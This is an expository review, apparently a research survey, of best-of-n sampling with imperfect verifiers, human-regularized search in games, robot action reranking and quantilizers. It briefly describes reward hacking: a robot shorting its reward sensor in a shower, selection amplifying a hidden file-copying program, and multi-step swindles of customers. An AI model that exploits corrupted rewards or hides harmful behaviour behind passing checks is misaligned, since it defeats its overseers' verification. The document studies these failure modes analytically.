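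The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. Extra attempts bring in more right answers that pass and more wrong answers that pass, always in the same proportion, so they only make it likelier that something passes. Iyengar proves that the chance of sending a right answer is exactly the accuracy above times 1 − (1 − s)^n, where s is the chance that a single attempt passes. With p = 1% and τ = 95%, this gives:

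| Attempts | Hit rate | Right answer sent, f = 5% | Right answer sent, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.95% | 0.95% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 16.1% | 59.0% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 16.1% | 86.7% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 16.1% | 90.6% |

At ten attempts, the worse verifier makes little difference because the main difficulty is finding any answer that passes. By 300 attempts, it misses most of the right answers the model has found.

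Extra attempts can still help indirectly, by letting the designer make the verifier stricter. Suppose a higher threshold cuts τ from 95% to 60% and f from 5% to 0.1%. Accuracy then rises from 16% to 86%, and the average number of attempts needed to get a pass rises from 17 to 143. This works only if right answers outscore wrong ones near the top of the score range. Mukherjee and colleagues show that the model's rate of good answers and this trade-off between the two error rates together determine exactly how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one.

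### Early verifiers in mathematics and programming

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the GSM8K problem set because even the largest language models did badly on school mathematics. They trained a second model, the verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct, and used its scores to choose the best of n candidates. A 6-billion-parameter solver with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter solver alone. Extra training data also helped this method more than it helped a solver without a verifier. But accuracy began to fall after about 400 candidates per problem, the same kind of decline that Gao and colleagues later measured with reward models.

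DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs for each programming contest problem (Li, Choi and colleagues, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, 2022). It ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99%. It then grouped the survivors by their outputs on further inputs and submitted at most ten, starting with one from each of the largest groups. In past contests it ranked on average around the middle of the human entrants. The grouping was important because the example tests were a weak verifier. It favored correct programs, since these all give the same outputs and incorrect programs can fail in many different ways.

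*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) compared a verifier trained on human judgements of each reasoning step with one trained only on final answers. The training data for the first included about 800,000 judgements of steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. Given 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, the verifier trained on steps chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the verifier trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. Final answers are less reliable for training because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

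### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between generating a correct solution and selecting it, on a much larger scale. They drew 10,000 solutions to each of 128 competition mathematics problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They tried three ways of choosing an answer: the most common one, the one a reward model scored highest, and the winner of a vote weighted by the reward model's scores.

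| Solutions per problem | Hit rate | Accuracy of the best selection method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.50% |
| 10,000 | 98.44% | 41.41% |

Generating a hundred times as many solutions raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Voting fails on many of these problems because the right answer turns up in fewer than 1% of attempts, so it can never be the most common. The reward model could in principle have selected it, but accuracy with the reward model levelled off at about the same point.

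The hit rate may overstate the models' ability because it counts a problem as solved if any attempt ends with the right answer. Pythia-160M, a very weak model, went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Many of those hits were probably lucky guesses, since the answers are often short numbers. Luck does not seem to explain most of the Llama model's hits, at least on easier problems. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 of its correct answers to GSM8K problems and judged over 90% of it sound. A better verifier would therefore have had real differences between solutions to detect.

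Repeated attempts did much better on programming tasks, where the researchers could test each attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs and feature requests from open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also solved more issues than a single attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the cost.

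But these figures are also hit rates, since they count an issue as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's tests. A developer with a new bug rarely has a test that can identify the correct fix, so a real system would have to rely on existing tests or on tests that a model writes.

The tests were also sometimes wrong. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, the test suite could pass a program on one run and fail it on another. In CodeContests, a set of competition problems, 35 of 122 test suites rejected at least one solution known to be correct, for example because the problem allowed several valid outputs but the tests accepted only one. False negatives like these mostly waste computing power, because the system can keep trying until a correct answer passes.

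### Weak tests and near misses

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of false positives using HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises with fairly limited tests. They had each model generate programs until one passed these tests, then checked whether that program was correct using HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests that other researchers had written for the same exercises.

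Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Several models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts, because even their passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

Iyengar's replication shows the opposite trend because it measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues' comparison of models measures the share of passing programs that are wrong. Across 17 models, Iyengar's false positive rate on HumanEval rises steadily with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model writes few wrong programs, but those few are often near misses that sparse tests don't catch.

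The formula for accepted answers reconciles the two. Suppose GPT-4o gets 90% of its attempts right and Vicuna 10%, every exercise is equally hard, and the tests never reject a correct program. Of the programs that pass the tests, 97% of GPT-4o's are then right, despite its much higher false positive rate, and 88% of Vicuna's are. So even with unlimited attempts, Vicuna does worse than the 90% GPT-4o gets on a single attempt without tests.

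Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a fixed penalty for a wrong one that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing power was free. For some weak models and large penalties, it was zero.

This happens because real sets of problems mix easy and hard ones. For a single problem, an answer that passes on the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be right as one that passes on the first. Across a mixed set, a late pass is a bad sign, because the easy problems have usually dropped out by then. Suppose half the problems have p = 50% and half have p = 1%, and the verifier has τ = 95% and f = 5% on both:

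| First pass comes on attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is right | 87% | 81% | 72% | 60% | 48% |

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the system should give up after four attempts. If the penalty is four times the reward, it should give up after two, and if the penalty is eight times the reward, it should never send an answer.

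Stroebl and colleagues found that, in every model they tested, incorrect programs that passed the tests also followed naming rules, comment guidelines and length limits less well than correct programs did. The tests did not check for any of these qualities.

### Judges that share mistakes

One remedy for an unreliable verifier is to require several verifiers to accept an answer. If two verifiers each have τ = 95% and f = 5% and make mistakes independently, then at p = 1% the probability that an accepted answer is correct rises from 16% with one verifier to 78% with both. A third raises it to 99%. But if the verifiers all accept the same wrong answers, the second and third don't improve accuracy.

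Iyengar's data on eight language models acting as judges lie somewhere between these extremes. The judges assessed answers that a larger Llama model wrote to two sets of questions. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls:

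| Questions | Acceptance of right answers | Acceptance of wrong answers | Change in right answers sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 93.1% → 95.5% | 50.7% → 53.4% | −0.3 to +0.1 points |
| GPQA | rose by 7% | fell by 25% | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

A majority vote amplifies the verdict most judges would already give. On MATH-500 it made wrong answers slightly more likely to pass, because a majority of judges already accepted so many of them. According to Iyengar, extra calls lower the ceiling on accuracy exactly when they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Nine calls met this condition on 61% of the MATH-500 problems, but on at most 14% of the GPQA questions.

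A system can learn how much weight to give each verifier instead of counting votes. Weaver, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the scores of many weak verifiers into one. According to *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026), it closes part of the gap between generating answers and verifying them. In Iyengar's comparison, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, against about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it gave only about 43%, worse than a single call to one judge. A verifier that works very well on one kind of question can therefore lower accuracy on another, and we can't tell this from its results on the first.

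Labelled examples would reveal the problem, but they cost money and take up experts' time. *FUSE* (2026) offers a way to combine verifiers without labelled examples. Such a method has to judge each verifier's reliability largely from how the verifiers agree and disagree, so it is likely to have trouble detecting a mistake they all share.

Iyengar takes the opposite approach and uses a small amount of labeled data to decide how to use the verifier. The method, SPLIT, starts with a sample of problems whose answers are known, typically with 8 to 64 attempts at each. It estimates how difficult the problems are and how often the verifier errs, then chooses the models, number of attempts and amount of checking that should work best within the budget. On new problems, versions of the method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every simple rule Iyengar tried, such as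 always using the strongest model or always checking as much as possible, fell at least 2.5 points short of that choice in at least one case.

One of Iyengar's tests shows why no fixed rule works. An agent tried to fix real software bugs, and a language model estimated the probability that each fix was correct. When the agent had only one attempt, discarding fixes rated below 50% lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the discarded fixes were correct and the agent had no others to submit. With four or more attempts, strict checking became worthwhile.

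Developers also need to retest the verifier whenever the proposer changes. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a large Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from a small one. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, the difference disappeared. Developers can't adjust a fixed set of pass-or-fail tests in this way.

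Most of the models that wrote the answers in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and current models solve far more of the same problems on the first try. A higher p raises the accuracy of accepted answers even with the same verifier, so the ceiling on these benchmarks is now higher. It is still low on problems that current models rarely solve.

### When checking is exact

A proof checker is a program that confirms every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. Barring bugs, it never accepts an invalid proof, however rare valid ones are. If one attempt in a million is valid, three million attempts have a 95% chance of including a valid proof, which the system will recognize. Stroebl and colleagues call this kind of checker an oracle verifier. The checker may reject or run out of time on some valid proofs, but the system can make up for that by trying again.

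The largest recent results in mathematics rely on checking of this kind. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Agents that work for days presumably do much more than draw independent samples. But because a proof checker verified the result, nobody had to trust the agents, and one success among thousands of failures was enough.

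A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes a given formal statement. Someone still has to make sure the statement means what the mathematicians intended. Brown and colleagues suggest extending exact checking to ordinary mathematics by having a system translate informal problems into Lean, a language for formal proofs. This would help a great deal, but mistranslations would create a new kind of false positive. The checker also can't distinguish an important theorem from a trivial one.

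Exact checking doesn't stop selection from amplifying hidden harms either. Suppose a verifier always judges correctly whether a program computes the right output. One program in 10,000 passes, and one in ten million passes and also secretly copies the user's files. A system that returns the first program to pass will return one that secretly copies files once in a thousand times, 10,000 times as often as a single unchecked draw would produce such a program. The increase is usually harmless for proofs, where correctness is nearly all that matters, but it may not be for software that people will run.

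### Choosing between research proposals

Many decisions, such as which research to pursue, have no equivalent of a proof checker. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, such as a question about why defences that do well in tests fail against new attacks. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each prompt, four of them assessed the proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

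Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements made with strong confidence. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these choices 77% of the time.

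The 19 models tested scored between 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 came first, and the others were all within the range that guessing could produce. Even Fable 5's result is weak evidence of skill. If 19 models guessed at random on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average, for the same reason that the top score in a large batch is misleading. Still, there is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess. More time to reason raised its accuracy from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score proposals one at a time.

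Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with the quality of the research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, although both they and the researchers were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt. Examples of the researchers' past preferences helped some models and hurt others. Models given these examples often relied on crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

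Newer models have not clearly done better. When Sarah Wang reran the TASTE benchmark in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other newer models scored near chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, by the commenter's estimate, and Fable 5 wrote relatively little reasoning and could not search the web. More effort might improve both sets of judgments and change which proposals count as better. The benchmark measures quality only by the researchers' opinions, so a model that judged proposals better than they did would be marked wrong wherever it disagreed with them. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) have built a much larger benchmark of 1,099 real research proposals, but its labels also come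 from human judgments, made by reviewers.

Models do far better when they can run experiments and see the results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and let them design a series of experiments while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half the computing power for experiments. Each problem had a measurable outcome, so the results soon revealed poor ideas. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar divide in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's published ones, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

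A rough calculation shows how much an evaluator's accuracy affects the gains from selection. Suppose the quality of proposals and the evaluator's errors are both normally distributed. If an evaluator orders 60% of pairs correctly, its scores then have a correlation of about 0.31 with true quality. At 77%, the correlation is about 0.75. Choosing the best of ten proposals improves quality by 0.48 standard deviations with the first evaluator and 1.15 with the second. The first evaluator would have to choose from several thousand proposals to match the second's gain from ten.

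## How human-like and how strong are game players and robots built this way?

In chess and Go, adding a little search to a model that imitates human players makes it much stronger and slightly more human-like. More search makes it stronger still but less human-like. In simulated control tasks, choosing among as few as five sampled actions often improves performance greatly, but very large samples sometimes undo part of the gain.

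Games are useful here because researchers can measure both resemblance and strength. To measure resemblance, they take positions from real games and count how often the system's top choice matches the move the person played. To measure strength, they have the system play. The rules determine the winner, so nobody has to predict a person's approval, and how good a move looks to a judge doesn't affect the result. The evaluators inside these systems can still misjudge a position, but researchers can correct them using millions of finished games. A customer-service assistant has nothing comparable, so results from games probably overstate how well the approach works elsewhere.

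### Search held close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL. It starts with a policy τ that imitates human games, then searches for a policy π that maximizes

expected value of π − λ · KL(π ‖ τ).

The weight λ sets how strongly search is penalized for departing from human play. At λ = 0 this is ordinary search, and a very large λ gives pure imitation. If the actions' values were fixed, the best policy would make each action's probability proportional to τ(a)·e^(value/λ), the same formula as for the KL penalty in language models. Suppose one action's expected score is 0.05 higher than another's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Search multiplies the better action's odds relative to the other by about 1.6 with λ = 0.1, and by about 150 with λ = 0.01.

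Jacob and colleagues prove that, in the long run, piKL's divergence from the imitation policy τ is at most D/λ, where D is the largest possible reward. The penalty is λ times the divergence, so departing from τ is worthwhile only if the extra reward covers the penalty, and the extra reward can't exceed D. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the limit is 10 nats at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at λ = 0.001, which barely restricts the policy.

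For chess and Go, the researchers used a standard tree search, which looks ahead by repeatedly trying the move with the highest

Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1).

Here Q(a) is the average result of move a so far, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries. The second term favours moves that people often play. After 50 tries, the system picks a move with probability proportional to n(a). This approximately maximizes value minus a KL penalty, with c corresponding to λ.

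The chess imitator was Maia, a network trained on online games between players rated 1900 to 1999. The Go imitator learned from professional games. The table shows how often each system matched the human move and how often it beat its own imitation policy:

| Setting | Chess: human moves matched | Chess: games won | Go: human moves matched | Go: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.2% | 50% | 57.8% | 50% |
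| c = 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| c = 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| c = 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| c = 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

As c decreases to 2, the system becomes both stronger and more human-like. Below 2, it keeps getting stronger but becomes less human-like, and at c = 0.5 it matches people less often than pure imitation does.

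Strength and human-likeness can both rise at first because the imitator is weaker than the people it copies. Maia plays hundreds of rating points below the 1900-rated players it imitates, probably because they calculate ahead and it doesn't. A little search supplies some of the missing calculation, so the system plays less like the imitator but more like the person. The results for different kinds of players fit this explanation. Search improved the match with 1900-rated players by 0.8 points in three-minute games and by 2.2 points in fifteen-minute games, where people have more time to think. For players rated around 1100, the best setting added only 0.2 points, and c = 2 already made the match worse.

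However, the share of matched moves is a crude measure of how human-like a system is. KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, still matches professionals' moves about 43% of the time. Search also improved a finer measure, the average log-probability the system assigns to the moves people played. But that measure, like imitation training, hardly penalizes a system for occasionally making a move no person would, so these experiments provide good evidence about typical moves but only weak evidence about rare ones.

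### When other players have to cooperate

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory and need one another's help to get it. Jacob and colleagues tested piKL on a version without conversation. For each player, the search considered up to 30 of the likeliest sets of orders under the imitation policy. One piKL player then faced six pure imitators, where an equal share of the score would be 14.3%:

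| λ | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0 (unrestricted search) | 46.5% |

At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders as accurately as imitation did and scored about 50% higher. At λ = 0.001, it was much stronger than imitation but less human-like. It still predicted human orders about 6% better than unrestricted search did, and it also scored higher.

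Unrestricted search also chose only from orders that the imitator rated as likely. Limiting the proposals to human-like ones was therefore not enough to keep the play human-like, because a rule that always picks the highest-value option can pick the least typical of 30 plausible options every time. Agents trained mainly by self-play were even less human-like, and two of them matched only 29% and 38% of human orders.

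Staying near human play can make a Diplomacy player stronger because its plans depend on what the others will do, and a search that assumes everyone plays optimally predicts people badly. The opponents in this test were programs that imitate people, which favours any system that predicts such play well. Against a mixed group of programs, piKL scored 32.9% and the best unrestricted search scored 31.3%, a difference small enough to be chance.

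A later system, Diplodocus, applied the same penalty during self-play training as well as during search. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both versions had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games.

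### Cicero's messages and filters

In December 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, presented Cicero, which plays the full game and negotiates privately in English. Its language model learned from 12.9 million messages in about 40,000 human games. Cicero produces a message in four steps:

1. A planner based on piKL predicts what every player will do and picks Cicero's own orders.
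2. From the orders that the recipient is likely to give, the planner picks the ones that would help Cicero most.
3. The language model writes a message that fits both sets of orders.
4. Several filters check the message and can reject it.

Giving the language model a plan improved its messages. Experts judged 93% of them consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% for a model that saw neither the plan nor the board. They rated 37% as notably high quality, compared with 21%.

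Cicero chooses its own orders by maximizing expected value plus 0.003 times the logarithm of their probability under the imitation policy. This has the same form as the penalty for unusual actions that fails to limit hidden harm, and it is mild. If a win counts as 1, an order that people would give a thousand times less often than another needs only 0.02 more expected value to be chosen over it. Cicero's planner gives human play more weight when it predicts the other players.

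The filters caught many bad messages but far from all of them:

| Filter | What it rejects | Result when experts checked it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 classifiers | Nonsense | Caught 83% of nonsensical messages |
| Plan check | Messages that don't fit the planned orders | Caught 65% of them, rejecting 24% of all messages |
| Value check | Messages likely to lower Cicero's own score, such as those that reveal an attack | Experts preferred accepted messages to rejected ones 62% of the time |

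A filter that rejects 24% of messages applies very little selection pressure, because it can make any remaining message at most 1.3 times as likely. The value check also discards poor messages rather than selecting the most persuasive one, so it avoids the search that finds the lie in the customer example. But weak filters let errors through. If 7% of the model's messages contradicted the plan and the plan check caught 65% of those, about 3% of the messages Cicero sent would still contradict it, or about four of the roughly 130 it sent per game.

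Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, and its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and it won an eight-game tournament within the league.

No message during the games suggested that a player had recognized Cicero as a machine, though one person voiced a suspicion afterwards. This is weaker evidence that Cicero resembles a human player than it sounds, because the organizers didn't tell players that a particular game included an AI, and negotiation turns lasted only five minutes. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that Cicero went undetected partly because of the time pressure and partly because people make mistakes similar to its own.

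The planner gave the language model the orders that Cicero intended to play, which kept Cicero's messages largely honest. But the planner recomputed the plan after every message, so a message that was accurate when Cicero sent it could be false by the end of the turn.

### Human-like chess since piKL

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a chess model called Allie on 91 million human games. It predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it, and who will win. The adaptive version searches more in positions where a person would think longer, with the same average amount of search as the standard version. The researchers tested the versions in thousands of online games against people:

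| Version | Human moves matched | Average gap from opponents' rating | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.7% | 127 points | 2136 |
| Standard search | 55.9% | 80 points | 2318 |
| Adaptive search | 55.9% | 49 points | 2528 |

Adaptive search added almost 400 rating points to Allie's strength against the strongest opponents without measurably reducing its resemblance to human players. Allie's evaluator learned only from the results of human games, so this strength did not come from a superhuman chess engine. The imitator alone could already produce most of the moves a very strong player would make, but it lost because it blundered in critical positions.

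Using a better imitator increases resemblance to human play much more than adding search does. Maia-3 (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, *Chessformer*, 2026) matches 57.1% of human moves on the same test positions without search, and it has less than a quarter as many parameters as Allie.

For the very best players, though, even Maia-3 predicts moves better with an engine's help. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) takes the 16 most likely moves according to a smaller version of Maia-3 and gives a second network an engine's score for each. The second network learns from human games how much those scores should change the predicted probabilities, rather than simply picking the highest-scoring move. In fast games by players rated above 3000, its top prediction was right 66.1% of the time, up from 60.1%.

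To isolate the engine's contribution, Carlson trained two networks that differed only in whether they received engine scores. The scores reduced prediction error by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. They helped most where Maia-3's top move was a tactical mistake that the person avoided. In Go, a similar test found an improvement for professionals but practically none for amateurs. *Matilda* measures only how well the system predicts people, so it doesn't show how well the system would play. Its small gains below 2800 are also hard to interpret, because few of those positions had engine scores.

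Move-matching accuracy may also miss much of what makes an individual's play distinctive. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that training a model on one player's games raised its average accuracy by only 0.5%, and takes this as a sign that accuracy is a poor measure of style.

### Choosing among recorded behaviours

Sample-and-rank methods are also common in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns only from recorded behaviour. *EMaQ* (Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu, 2020) trains a model to imitate the recordings and several networks to estimate an action's total future reward. At each step, the system samples N actions from the imitator and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. It scores each action by the lowest of the networks' estimates to guard against overrated actions. Carey's control experiments instead selected whole recordings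 before training an imitator.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (2022) describes N as setting a point between evaluating past behaviour, at N = 1, and full optimization, as N approaches infinity. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that with exact value estimates, a larger N never gives a worse policy. An earlier method, BCQ, also adjusted each sampled action to raise its estimated value. EMaQ drops that step, so it takes only actions that its imitator proposes.

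In tests with N from 5 to 400, most of the benefit often came at N = 5. In one simulation, the recordings came from an agent that moved a running robot at random and earned a total reward of about zero. Picking the best of five random actions at each step raised the reward to about 2,000. With some other recordings, performance declined as N grew. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that larger samples contain more unusual actions, whose values the networks can badly overestimate.

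On harder tasks the best N varied widely. Scores here run from 0 to 100:

| Task | Imitation | EMaQ | Best N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, partial recordings | 46.2 | 74.6 | 8 |
| Kitchen, complete recordings | 27.2 | 36.9 | 64 |
| Small maze | 59.0 | 91.0 | 100 |
| Medium maze | 0.7 | 0.0 | none |

The researchers picked the best N after seeing the results, so these gains are somewhat optimistic. In the medium maze, where imitation almost never succeeded, selection didn't help.

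Two types of imitator earned almost identical rewards when the system simply copied them. When the system selected among their proposals instead, one type did much worse than the other. It often fell below earlier methods, and larger samples did not steadily improve its results. A test of pure imitation can therefore miss errors that appear once the system selects among proposals, such as the customer-service model's very rare promise of a million-pound refund.

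### Reranking a robot's actions

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The models learn largely from demonstrations, and sampling one repeatedly gives different movements for the same situation. Researchers have tried several kinds of evaluator for choosing among them:

- **Closeness to the demonstrator.** *RoboMonkey* (2025) builds pairs of sampled actions, labels the one nearer to the demonstrated action as better, and trains a verifier on those labels.
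- **Progress on the task.** The verifier in *VeriSpace* (2026) judges whether a movement makes sense in space and brings the robot closer to its goal.
- **Past results.** *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps the robot's model fixed and trains the verifier on the outcomes of its earlier attempts.
- **The model's own confidence.** *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) compares the model's predictions with those it makes when part of its input is hidden, and uses the difference to choose an action.

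The confidence method consistently improved the models it was tested on, in simulation and on real robots. Its developers argue that separate verifiers fail in conditions that weren't in their training data, which would seriously limit a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

*RoboMonkey*'s verifier is trained to score the demonstrator's actions highest, so a good one should make the robot both more human-like and more capable, at least until a task requires outperforming the demonstrator. A verifier trained on task results can help the robot outperform the demonstrator, but its training doesn't directly favor human-like movements. A success rate wouldn't show this difference in human-likeness, because it records only whether the robot finished the task.

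Some of these systems also score movements that the original model did not propose. *RoboMonkey* fits a bell curve to a few sampled movements and draws more candidates from it, which is faster than running the model again. If half the samples pass to the left of a glass and half to the right, the curve will also produce movements straight into the glass. *RoVer* (2025) trains its evaluator to predict a direction in which an action could improve, then generates new candidates along it. In both cases, the best-of-n cap on density ratios no longer applies, and the verifier has to detect bad movements that no demonstrator would have made.

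## What happens when selection is repeated over many steps or training rounds?

Limits on density ratios multiply across steps, so mild selection at every step can make a whole sequence of actions far more likely than it was under imitation. Selection also compounds when developers train a model on its own selected outputs and then select again. If training reproduces the selected distribution exactly each time and the score stays the same, ten rounds of best-of-4 are as strong as a single round of best-of-1,048,576.

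### Five mild steps

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given what came before. If selection can make each step up to 1/q times as likely, it can make a sequence of T steps up to (1/q)^T times as likely. With q = 0.1 and five steps, that is a factor of 100,000.

If a swindle takes five replies to a customer, and at each stage a person would go ahead 10% of the time, people complete it once in 100,000 conversations. If going ahead always gets the highest score, a 0.1-quantilizer completes it every time, although each reply stays within the single-decision bound. The increase is much smaller if people who start the swindle usually finish it. If they start once in a thousand conversations and go ahead 90% of the time at each later stage, the quantilizer can make the full swindle only about 15 times as likely, because it can raise the probability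 of each later step only from 90% to 100%.

Shorter steps weaken the limit further. A system that picks each word of a 500-word reply from the top half of the base distribution could make some replies 2^500 (about 3 × 10^150) times as likely as they were under the base distribution.

Harm doesn't compound in a series of independent games whose scores and hidden costs add up, a case Taylor considered. The single-decision bound covers each game separately, so the total hidden cost is at most 1/q times an imitator's, however many games there are. If an imitator answering 100 unrelated customers would send 0.1 lies on average, a 0.1-quantilizer would send at most one. The larger factor matters when early actions change later situations, or when several harmless-looking actions combine to cause harm.

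### Selecting once, among whole plans

A designer can instead draw complete plans and pick at random from the top tenth of those. No plan then becomes more than ten times as likely, however long it is. But good plans are rarer than good steps. If one choice in ten is excellent at each of five steps, independently, only one plan in 100,000 is excellent throughout:

| Rule | Average number of excellent steps | Largest density ratio for the plan |
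|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.5 | 1 |
| Top 63% at each step | 0.8 | 10 |
| Top tenth of whole plans | 1.9 | 10 |
| Top tenth at each step | 5.0 | 100,000 |

The last two rules both require about 50 sampled steps per plan. Taylor's optimality theorem implies that, for a given limit on the whole plan, selecting once gains more than spreading the selection over the steps. The gain per step shrinks in longer plans because good and bad luck average out. Over 100 steps, imitation averages 10 excellent choices, and the top tenth of plans averages only 15 or 16.

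Selecting whole plans also requires knowing how they would turn out. An assistant can't hold ten conversations with the same customer and keep the best one. It could simulate the customer, but then the ranking would depend on how accurate the simulation was. Carey avoided this problem by ranking recordings of finished games, so a policy that exactly imitated the top 1% would make any whole game at most 100 times as likely as it was among all the recordings.

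### States where the reward is wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies quantilizing to an agent that moves among a finite set of states. The agent sees the true reward in most states but a corrupt one in a few. In one example, a house robot stands in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor, which then outputs the maximum reward.

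If any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent can do well in every case. For every world, there is another where the true rewards are reversed but the agent sees exactly the same thing, so a strategy that works in one fails in the other. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most a share x of the states is corrupt. They also assume that good states are common, meaning that if rewards range from 0 to 1, at least a share 1 − δ of the states has a true reward of δ or more, for every δ. Their third assumption is that the agent can reach any state and stay there.

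Their agent first visits every state. It then lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays in it. The guarantee takes three steps:

1. At most a share x / (1 − δ) of the listed states is corrupt.
2. The others are worth at least δ, so the expected true reward is at least δ·(1 − x / (1 − δ)).
3. The best choice is δ = 1 − √x, which guarantees (1 − √x)².

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the agent gets at least 0.94 out of 1.

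The quantilizing agent makes its random choice only once. In one counterexample, a single action leads to a good state, while many others lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better. Agents that add some randomness to every action spend nearly all their time in the corrupt state, while the quantilizing agent picks each state half the time.

Picking at random among high-scoring policies doesn't work either, because hundreds of them may reach the same corrupt state by different routes and collect their reward there. The general version of the agent therefore looks for policies that draw their rewards from separate sets of states. It picks a state at random from these sets and follows the policy that draws reward from that state. Everitt and colleagues consider this version impractical to run, and its guarantee is weak when the agent must spend most of its time travelling between rewards.

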